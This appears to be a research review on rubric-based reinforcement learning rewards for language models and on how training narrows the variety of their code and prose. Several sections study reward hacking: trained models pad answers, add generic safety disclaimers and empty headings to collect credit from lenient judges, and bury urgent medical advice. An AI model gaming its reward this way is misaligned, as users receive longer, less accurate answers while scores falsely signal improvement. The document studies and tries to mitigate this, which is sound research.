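### Dropping criteria at random

At each training step, Rubric Dropout removes a random share $f$ of a prompt's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. With $m_k = 1$ for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward becomes

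$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k \, w_k \, c_k(x, y)}{\sum_k m_k \, w_k}$$

The program scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could win merely because its criteria were easier. When the prompt comes up again, the program makes a new draw. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, which grades all the criteria at once anyway.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every answer's expected advantage by the same factor, $1 - f$, so it doesn't change which answers win on average. It also adds noise, and the amount depends on where an answer's lead comes from.

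Suppose two answers both beat the group's average by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the single-criterion lead is either 4 points or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the other lead has a standard deviation of 1. Training follows a noisy signal more slowly, so dropout should slow the learning of shortcuts that depend on one criterion more than the learning of broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

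The intuition fits generic criteria less well. Dropout is applied separately to each prompt, so at a 50% rate, a criterion that appears in every rubric still counts for about half the prompts at each step. A template that satisfies it would still be rewarded regularly.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. In the rubric for nursemaid's elbow, three criteria cover the same point, that the injury becomes rare in older children. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a whole.

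The table gives the outside judge's average score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
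| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The 8-billion-parameter science model still lost 18.0 points from its peak with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. The benefit was greatest on criteria that require analysis. At step 600, the science answers met 55.9% of comparison criteria with 50% dropout and 41.9% without it. For criteria that require examples, the figures were 63.4% with 50% dropout and 59.5% without it.

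Nearly every figure in the table comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The 3-point gain in that row may therefore be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science model.

### Does the collapse always happen?

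Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested Rubric Dropout separately on Qwen3-4B and found that it raised scores by 1.3 to 4.2 points on four chat, science and medicine benchmarks. Without dropout, however, their science model's ResearchQA score barely fell, from a peak of 79.97 to an average of 79.56 late in training. In Yang and colleagues' work, the model of the same size fell from a peak of 63.2 to an average of 41.6 over the same steps.

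The training judges may explain part of the difference. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, while Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which is lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the majority view of three frontier models. On science answers, 19.8% of its verdicts accepted a criterion that the majority rejected, compared with 5.5% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. If a judge gives credit for a heading without checking the text below it, a model can increase its reward by adding sections with no real content.

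Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of these two judges. In medicine, training with GPT-4o-mini raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, but it fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 31.6%. The two Qwen3-4B studies also differ in their training prompts, the number of samples per prompt and how they graded answers, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to the judge. But a collapse as large as the one Yang and colleagues report is not inevitable.

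### What careful judges still reward

Better judging did not fix everything. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the trained model and the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to the mix of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that guard against errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. A language model sorted the criteria into types, and the table shows how training changed the share of each type that the answers met.

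| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Something left out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

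Safety disclaimers rose the most. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical question, so a model can learn it once and add it everywhere.

Judges who did not have the rubric rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the criteria for including content tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. The model probably made more mistakes because it said more.

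Mahmoud and colleagues describe these links as correlations. They did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to see whether the padding went away. They told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have made some ratings fall further.

Including a criterion for brevity may not stop a model from padding its answers. When Xia and colleagues trained a chat model with rubrics, its total score rose throughout, but its score on the conciseness criteria fell steadily. The rubrics gave more weight to qualities that the model could improve by writing more. The researchers then normalised each group of criteria separately before averaging them, so that a group with many criteria no longer dominated. With this change, answers at the end of training were 13% shorter, and the model's average score on a chat benchmark late in training was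 72.5 instead of 67.4.

Judges may also fail to notice excess length. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of 100 synthetic chatbot answers. The model recognised 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long.

### Missing criteria, or the way of adding them up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the damage to adding the criteria together. In a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a hard one. For example, a medical answer that buries the advice to call an ambulance can recover the lost points with reminders about rest and fluids.

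The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the standard sum and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each question, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

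One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The incentive existed before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. So a model could drop its most important advice, add a medical term and still get a higher reward.

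The remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not. Failing any one criterion makes the product zero. Each group also has a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains.

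Suppose a clear referral and a reminder to drink fluids each have a weight of 1 in a rubric with a total weight of 10. The model gets the referral right 10% of the time and never includes the reminder. If the weights are simply summed, adding the reminder to every answer raises the expected reward by 0.1. If the two criteria are grouped, so that they count only when both are met, adding it raises the expected reward by only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Once the model gets the referral right 90% of the time, adding the reminder raises the grouped reward by 0.18.

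These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter medical model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Standard sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Standard sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Standard sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points, and using a single rating for the whole list recovered 10.7. That kind of rating also did best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific tests.

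This is good evidence that the sum does harm, but missing criteria may do harm too. Another run kept the sum and added a criterion to every rubric that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as high as with grouping. Some gain was likely because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, but the result still fits Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave out important qualities. Among these medical runs without a KL penalty, a single overall rating with the extra criterion gave the best result, 44.1.

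ProRubric's appropriateness score also remains well below the untrained model's 54.1. It still sums scores across groups, so extra material can still raise the reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Under the standard sum, a strong KL penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mainly by limiting how much the model learned, since coverage reached only 28.4.

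The size of the fall depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. Judges also disagree about whether longer answers are worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained science model's answers in nearly every pair with a clear verdict, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90%.

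The effect also varied by domain. On a common set of four criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the improvement in writing. These scores measure how well an answer serves the user, so they could fall even if a model's answers stayed varied.

### When one kind of answer scores best

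In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training methods that protect variety had no advantage on moral reasoning. Such methods might be expected to do better if rubric rewards push models toward one kind of answer. The study used *MoReBench*, a benchmark of moral dilemmas that allow several defensible conclusions.

Most of the methods they compared, including GRPO, maximise the expected reward. The exception, FlowRL, trains the model toward a distribution in which an answer's probability grows with its reward, so two equally good answers should end up equally likely. The table gives the average score of a single answer on practical dilemmas and on questions that name a moral theory.

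| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B, theories | Llama 3.1 8B, dilemmas | Llama 3.1 8B, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored above FlowRL in every column, while GRPO itself, the method used in most of the rubric experiments, scored below FlowRL in all of them. DAPO also changes how prompts are sampled and how much each update is limited, so its lead may have little to do with how it handles variety.

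Zhang and colleagues explain the result by how similar the high-scoring answers are to one another. They mapped answers by meaning for six cases and found that high-scoring moral answers clustered more tightly than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems. If the reward favours a narrow range of answers, a method can concentrate on that range without losing reward, and searching more widely wastes effort on answers that score lower.

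The cluster may come from the rubric rather than from morality. Two answers can weigh the same stakeholders in the same order, as a rubric might ask, and still reach opposite conclusions. The study's later version, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, narrows the finding to current rubric-based rewards and says the results do not make diversity unimportant.

The scores don't show whether answers stayed varied after training. Zhang and colleagues report the average over one answer or over eight, and a model that repeated one good answer eight times would score no lower on either measure. The same small judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-5, scored answers in both training and evaluation. It agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the dilemmas set but only 69% of the theories set. Without an outside judge like the one Yang and colleagues used, we can't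 tell how much of DAPO's gain a stronger judge would confirm.

### How far this applies to code

None of these studies trained a model to write programs. Their evidence is also not fully independent. Yang et al., Mahmoud et al., Xia et al. and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all trained Qwen models on rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, so a flaw in it could affect all four.

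The findings probably apply best to the prose that coding models write, such as explanations and descriptions of changes. No test checks it, and in chat, the judges that Mittal and colleagues studied preferred longer explanations than developers did. A rubric that rewards a summary, a list of edge cases and a note on limitations could easily lead a model to write the same three headings for every change, however small.

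Programs are better protected from becoming templates because they can be tested. If only working programs get credit for quality, the tests act like one of ProRubric's groups, and a high score elsewhere can't make up for failing them. Among programs that pass, though, the scores for each quality criterion are usually still added together. Criteria such as "handles errors" or "documents each function" recur across prompts and reward programs for including something, and extra error handling rarely makes a test fail. Padding of this kind would change surface style and sometimes implementation.

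Analyser scores tend to favour shorter code, because they mostly subtract points for faults and each extra line can add one. This fits Kadam's finding that analyser-only rewards tend to shorten code. The medical rubrics, by contrast, made answers two to four times as long. The template a coding model learns may therefore depend on whether its reward counts good features or faults.

A single template would score poorly on rubrics written for a specific repository. The risk with these rubrics is that every attempt at a task converges on the fix described in the rubric. The prose studies did not measure whether a model still finds different ways to solve one problem, so they offer no evidence on this risk.

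## Would the variety shrink without quality scores?

A model can lose variety when it trains with tests as its only reward, and also in earlier stages of training that involve no tests. A quality score is responsible only for any further narrowing. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tests alone in *Beyond Pass@k*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on Python problems from MBPP, which contains short beginner exercises, and from Code-Contest and TACO-Cobalt, which contain competition problems. They then compared each trained model with its original version on 915 test problems, making 2,745 comparisons across the three models.

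### Measuring how alike programs are

A comparison of programs as plain text would count a renamed variable as a difference. Le Bronnec and colleagues instead used JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code that largely ignores names, comments and formatting. It gives two programs $y_i$ and $y_j$ a similarity $s(y_i, y_j)$ between 0 and 1, based on how much of their structure matches. The JPlag diversity of $n$ programs is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

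$$\text{JDiv} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

One MBPP problem asks for the largest value in a list of mixed types. Two solutions that filter the list the same way but use different variable names have a similarity of 1.00. A solution that loops over the list has a similarity of 0.68 with one that filters it. Counting shared words would reverse the ranking, giving the first pair 0.45 and the second 0.56.

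Suppose a model writes four programs, three that filter the list and one that loops. Three of the six pairs have a similarity of 1.00 and three have 0.68, so the average similarity is 0.84 and the diversity is 0.16. If the fourth program also filtered the list, the diversity would be 0. JPlag diversity measures variety in implementation more reliably than variety in approach, because two programs can use the same algorithm and still have little matching structure.

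The Vendi score estimates how many distinct outputs a set contains. Le Bronnec and colleagues computed it from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar pieces of code close together. The similarities between $K$ programs form a matrix with $K$ rows and columns. After division by $K$, its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to one, and the score is

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

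If programs are identical within each group and completely different between groups, each eigenvalue is one group's share of the programs. Four identical programs score 1, and four completely different ones score 4. A three-to-one split gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75, while an even split into two groups scores 2.

### Training on tests alone

The table shows how three ways of rewarding test results changed the models. Changes in Pass@k are averages in percentage points.

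| | Correctness only | Pass@k training | PKPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPlag diversity fell | 57.2% | 32.4% | 38.9% |
| JPlag diversity rose | 36.1% | 66.9% | 60.0% |
| Average change in JPlag diversity | −0.046 | +0.123 | +0.083 |
| Vendi score fell | 65.3% | 26.6% | 42.4% |
| Vendi score rose | 33.3% | 73.3% | 57.6% |
| Average change in Vendi score | −0.53 | +0.32 | −0.13 |
| Change in Pass@1 | +9.5 | +4.5 | +7.2 |
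| Change in Pass@100 | +10.6 | +12.4 | +15.5 |

Correctness-only training, which rewards every program that passes, made programs more alike in most comparisons. This fits the drift that Sinha and colleagues derived, in which the more common of two equally good solutions becomes even more common. But JPlag diversity fell only slightly on average. In the four-program example, replacing the loop with a filter would lower it by more than three times as much. The fall in the Vendi score looks larger because the trained models' average scores were only 1.2 to 3.2.

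The 2,745 comparisons come from nine training runs per method, so they are far from independent. But Le Bronnec and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B five times on MBPP and on TACO-Cobalt, and its diversity after correctness-only training varied little between runs. All three models are small and the programs are short, so the effect could be larger or smaller for agents that edit whole projects.

Some of the lost variety may not be worth keeping, because the figures in the table include incorrect programs, and a model that makes fewer mistakes loses the variety among them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated this effect from narrowing among correct programs for Olmo 3 7B by measuring variety among all outputs and then among correct outputs only. Narrowing among correct programs accounted for 38% of the loss on MBPP and less than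 10% on HumanEval. These models had also learned from example answers and preferences, so the shares could differ for a model trained on tests alone.

Sampling more randomly can restore some variety. Le Bronnec and colleagues doubled the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, for a Qwen3-4B model trained only for correctness. Its JPlag diversity on MBPP rose from 0.297 to 0.417, slightly above the 0.389 that Pass@k training reached at the normal temperature. The model could still produce other implementations, but the higher temperature lowered Pass@1.

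### Why it matters who gets the credit

Let $c_i$ be 1 if program $i$ passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Correctness-only training adds up the $c_i$ in a group, so every passing program receives credit. A correct implementation that the model already writes often therefore receives credit often.

Pass@k training instead gives the group a single reward if at least one program passes. It then credits each program with the difference it made to the group:

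$$A_i = \max_j c_j - \max_{j \neq i} c_j$$

In a group of ten programs, a program gets a credit of 1 only if it is the only one to pass. If two or more pass, the group would still succeed if any one of them were removed, so all ten get zero. The experiments used a centred version of this formula. PKPO applies the same idea to larger groups by averaging the credit over every possible subset of ten.

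A passing program earns credit only if the other nine fail. If each program passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of that is $(1-p)^9$, which is 39% when $p$ is 0.1 but only 0.2% when $p$ is 0.5. Most of the credit therefore goes to rare successes on hard problems. Once the model solves a problem fairly reliably, training almost stops reinforcing its usual solution, so that solution has less chance to crowd out the others.

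Among correct programs alone, JPlag diversity was higher after Pass@k training than after correctness-only training for every model on every benchmark, so more mistakes can't fully explain the extra variety. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, diversity was 0.477 compared with 0.275. However, Pass@k training produced a smaller average gain in Pass@1, which matters more than Pass@100 to a user who sees only one answer.

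None of these rewards explicitly scores style or variety, and all of them use the same test results. Changing only how credit is divided within the group can therefore reverse the effect on variety, even without the penalty for near-duplicates that Le Bronnec and colleagues also tried.

### When broken programs count as variety

Preference tuning trains a model on choices that people or other models made between answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects both programs and stories. For the programs, they removed the goal from 108 competition problems and left only a description of the input, so a model could write any function that accepted that input. They drew 32 programs per task from models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

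The researchers measured variety in wording, syntax and behaviour. They compared syntax after replacing all the names with standard ones. For behaviour, a program counted as valid if it ran without an error and returned a value for every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same values. The behaviour score is the number of different valid behaviours divided by 32.

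The table compares preference-tuned models with models trained only to imitate example answers. The effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the preference-tuned models had less variety.

| Kind of variety | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | −0.83 | −0.05 |
| Syntax | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Behaviour | +0.77 | −1.31 |

Preference tuning seems to make code more uniform in form when broken programs are included. Among valid programs alone, the differences in wording and syntax are not statistically significant. Much of the apparent loss of variety may therefore have been among programs that didn't work.

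The result for behaviour reverses in the other direction, because preference tuning produced more valid programs but also more duplicates among them. For example, a model that writes 16 valid programs out of 32, with 10 different behaviours, scores 10/32, or 0.31. If it writes 28 valid programs with 12 behaviours after preference tuning, its score rises to 12/32, or 0.38. A user gets more distinct working programs, but any two valid programs are more likely to do the same thing. To compare valid programs, Shypula and colleagues used the share of pairs that differed, because the original score tends to fall as a set gets larger.

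This behaviour score would not measure the variety of correct solutions to an ordinary coding task. If the tests allow only one correct output for each input, all correct programs behave alike on them. A model that solved a problem with 32 different algorithms would score 1/32, the same as a model that wrote one algorithm 32 times. The study is good evidence that preference tuning need not reduce the range of things a model's programs do, but it doesn't show whether the model still solves the same problem in several ways.

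The preference-tuned group also mixes models that had gone through reinforcement learning with models that had gone only through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Across all programs, syntactic variety fell by 0.90 standard deviations with DPO and by 2.43 with reinforcement learning.

In stories, preference tuning increased the variety of wording by 1.48 standard deviations. Evidence about wording in prose can therefore be misleading about whether variety in code rises or falls.

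### Where the variety goes

Before a developer adds a test-based reward, a model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B through these stages. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including code, mathematics, summaries and stories, and measured how far apart the outputs' embeddings were. The table gives each stage's average effect as a share of the base model's variety.

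| Version | Imitation | Preference tuning | Verifiable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. It lost most of its variety while learning from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from the model this stage produced and regained some variety by imitating answers from a wider range of models. It then lost more variety than Think did in preference tuning, perhaps because it had more left to lose. Both versions ended up with nearly the same amount of variety, so the data had much more effect on when variety was lost than on how much remained.

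RL-Zero skipped both earlier stages and trained the base model directly with verifiable rewards. The versions trained on code kept 88% of their variety on average, and one of them kept 90% on code tasks. This suggests that test-based rewards have a fairly small effect on variety, consistent with the small fall in JPlag diversity after correctness-only training.

But RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because it changed so little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its six versions answered between 50% and 61% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Longer or more effective training on tests could narrow a model further.

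### Does the narrowing start in pretraining?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that imitation mostly reveals preferences a model picked up in pretraining. Their evidence comes from open-ended prose. They asked Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models 100 questions already known to produce similar answers, and compared the answers' embeddings after each training stage. Identical texts would have a similarity of 1.

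| Model | After imitation | After preference tuning | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Answers were already similar after imitation training, and verifiable rewards had almost no further effect on their similarity. Fortier and colleagues describe the effect of preference tuning as modest too, but it was substantial for Tülu. In the 8-billion-parameter model, preference tuning reduced the remaining dissimilarity by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198.

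To find out where the similarity came from, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand example answers, including 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics. The model still came to favour certain comparisons, such as time to a river. Adding a single example of the favourite comparison for a topic raised its share to 48% to 92% of the model's answers. A single example of an unlikely comparison, time to a sandwich, had no such effect. The model learned an unlikely comparison for time only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

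Base models also gave these favourite answers without any further training. When the prompt began like a chatbot's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The answers were more varied when the prompt was a plain request to complete the sentence.

This is good evidence that imitation can bring out existing preferences. The training examples still matter, because Think and Instruct came from the same base model and lost different amounts of variety during imitation. The metaphors covered only five topics, and the researchers did not trace the favourites to particular pretraining data. Pretraining may also have included chatbot-like text, which they suggest is one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

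If code works the same way, a base model's usual way of writing a function is the one that later training is most likely to amplify. A quality score that favours that way would then speed up a process already under way.

### Four checkpoints of one fiction writer

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, also compared stages of training, but only on fiction. They had four checkpoints of one 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue human short stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*. For those stories, they measured how much the style varied between continuations. With the human authors' variance set to 1, the base model's was 6.03. It fell to 0.84 after imitation and 0.49 after preference tuning, and was 0.52 after training with verifiable rewards.

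Imitation seems to have caused most of the loss of variety in these numbers, but they compare continuations of different stories. The researchers also compared five continuations of the same opening, which is closer to narrowing as defined here. Imitation reduced the variance among those continuations by only 17%. After preference tuning and verifiable rewards, it was 57% to 63% below the base model's level. So which stage has the largest effect depends on whether continuations are compared across prompts or within one.

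The change from the base model to the imitation-trained model is also hard to interpret because the prompt changed along with the training. The base model received only the opening of a story, while later versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. *Narrative Flattening* shows the stage at which the style changed, but not which data or reward changed it.

Verifiable rewards had almost no further effect on the variety of the fiction. This is weak evidence about code, because a program can test code but can't check whether a short story is correct. RL-Zero's code versions did lose somewhat more variety than its other versions.

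### What is left for quality scores to explain?

These studies don't show exactly how much variety each training stage removes. Imitation removed the most in Olmo 3 7B, at 38% to 62%, but part of that loss may come from pretraining. Preference tuning removed 4% to 23%, and in fiction it may have had the largest effect on the variety of answers to the same prompt. Verifiable rewards had a smaller effect in most of these comparisons. For code, the best available estimates are a loss of about 10% in RL-Zero and an average fall of 0.046 in JPlag diversity. Each stage's effect also depends on how much variety the earlier stages left, so a developer can't subtract these numbers from the total loss and attribute the rest to a quality score.

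Preference tuning also partly overlaps with quality scores. A GPT model picked the better answer in some of the preference pairs used for Instruct. If that model favoured a conventional style, some of the variety lost in preference tuning was lost to the same kind of pressure that an LLM judge's quality score applies. Treating all of that loss as a baseline would then understate how much quality scores reduce variety.

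The fairest test compares two copies of the same model, one trained on tests alone and the other on tests plus a quality score. Comparing the second copy with the untrained model would mix the effects of the quality score with those of the tests. Robeyns and Aitchison trained such pairs, as did Yao and colleagues, but neither group measured variety, so it remains unknown how much the quality score reduces variety further, if at all.

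JPlag diversity alone could also miss the most likely effect, a change in surface style. An analyser or judge may reward comments and descriptive names, which JPlag is designed to ignore. Two models could have the same JPlag diversity even if one of them had adopted a single style of naming and commenting.

A quality score may also have little variety left to remove. On most tasks that a program can check, the fully trained Olmo models' correct answers had Vendi scores of 1.3 to 1.6, even though each model made 16 attempts per prompt. If a model already gives nearly the same solution every time, a quality score can still change which solution that is. Measures of variety would barely change, even if the new solution were more conventional than the old one.

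## Does code converge in wording only, or also in approach?

Le Bronnec and colleagues measured variety with JPlag, which compares the structure of programs, so their results can't show whether models choose the same algorithms. Several newer studies compare approaches more directly. Some examine the output of finished models, and others code that people wrote before and after AI assistants became common. None compared a model with a copy trained without a quality score, so none can show that such a score caused its findings.

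### Fifty attempts at one problem

Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, had 24 models solve 1,000 programming-competition problems in C++, with 50 attempts at each. They compared the correct programs with correct human solutions to the same problems. They estimated the number of distinct programs with the Vendi score, using an embedding model they trained on LLM judges' verdicts about whether two programs use different algorithms.

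Human solutions scored 14.27 for variety on average. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, even though it had about 43 correct programs per problem and the human set had about 27. Larger sets tend to score higher, so comparing equal numbers of programs is fairer. With equal numbers, the model scored 4.18 and the human solutions 13.29, so the model's score was 31% of the human score.

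The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Few competition problems have 14 different algorithms, so the score probably also counts differences in implementation. The embedding model is only moderately accurate too. Given one pair of programs that LLM judges rated similar and one they rated different, it ranks the pairs correctly about 73% of the time.

The human set may also be unusually varied. The median problem had 185 accepted human solutions, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose the smaller set they used for comparison. When they built the benchmark, they deliberately picked solutions that were unlike each other. If the comparison set includes those solutions, the human score is too high.

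The human solutions also came from many authors, whereas each model is in effect one author. Pooling the programs of all 24 models makes the comparison more even, but the pool still scored only 6.69. One model scored higher than the pool when the prompt asked for variety. The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B, with equal numbers of model and human programs in each row.

| How the researchers sampled | Programs that were correct | Model's score | Human score | Share of human variety |
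|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 76.8% | 4.14 | 13.15 | 31% |
| Separate attempts, higher temperature | 76.4% | 4.58 | 13.16 | 35% |
| Five solutions in one answer | 73.0% | 7.45 | 13.01 | 57% |
| Repeated requests for a different solution | 74.2% | 8.83 | 13.31 | 66% |

For the last row, the model wrote up to five solutions in sequence. After the first, each prompt included the earlier solutions and required a fundamentally different approach. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs from both the model and humans, this method reached 70.5% of human variety. The model could therefore produce many approaches that it rarely used unprompted, with little loss of accuracy. The weaker model Phi-4 gained much less variety from the same method, and its share of correct programs fell from 31% to 24%.

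Models also tended to use the approach that was more common among people. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan took two different human solutions and measured how often models and people wrote something close to each. The model and human frequencies had a correlation of 0.695. Together with the low Vendi scores, this suggests that models concentrate on approaches that are already common. The correlation alone doesn't show narrowing, because a model that matched human proportions exactly would have a correlation of 1.

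The 24 models range from CodeLlama (2023) to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the smallest has half a billion parameters. The share of correct programs ranged from 0.9% to 80.9%. Twenty-two models have open weights, and none comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. An average over this group would be a poor guide to the tools most programmers use now, so the results for the strongest models matter most.

### Kaggle before and after ChatGPT

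People who work with a model may still produce varied code, because they decide what to ask for and can edit the output. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants build machine-learning systems for a shared task. The submissions date from 2019 to mid-2026, both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

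Most submissions that set a random seed came to use the same value, 42. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone can repeat the run. Programmers usually treat the value as unimportant, but many have long used 42 as a joke about Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026. According to Burtch's regression, the share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and 1.2 points a month afterwards.

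To compare more than the seeds, Burtch removed the comments, masked the seed values and represented each submission in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, counts tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens, and gives more weight to those that are rare across submissions. Two programs are close if they share unusual wording, such as a rare variable name. The second, an embedding from the code-search model Voyage code-3, places programs close together if they do similar things.

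Burtch checked this distinction on 25 artificial programs, each combining one of five machine-learning methods with one of five naming schemes. The table shows the average distance between pairs of programs.

| Pair of programs | TF-IDF distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

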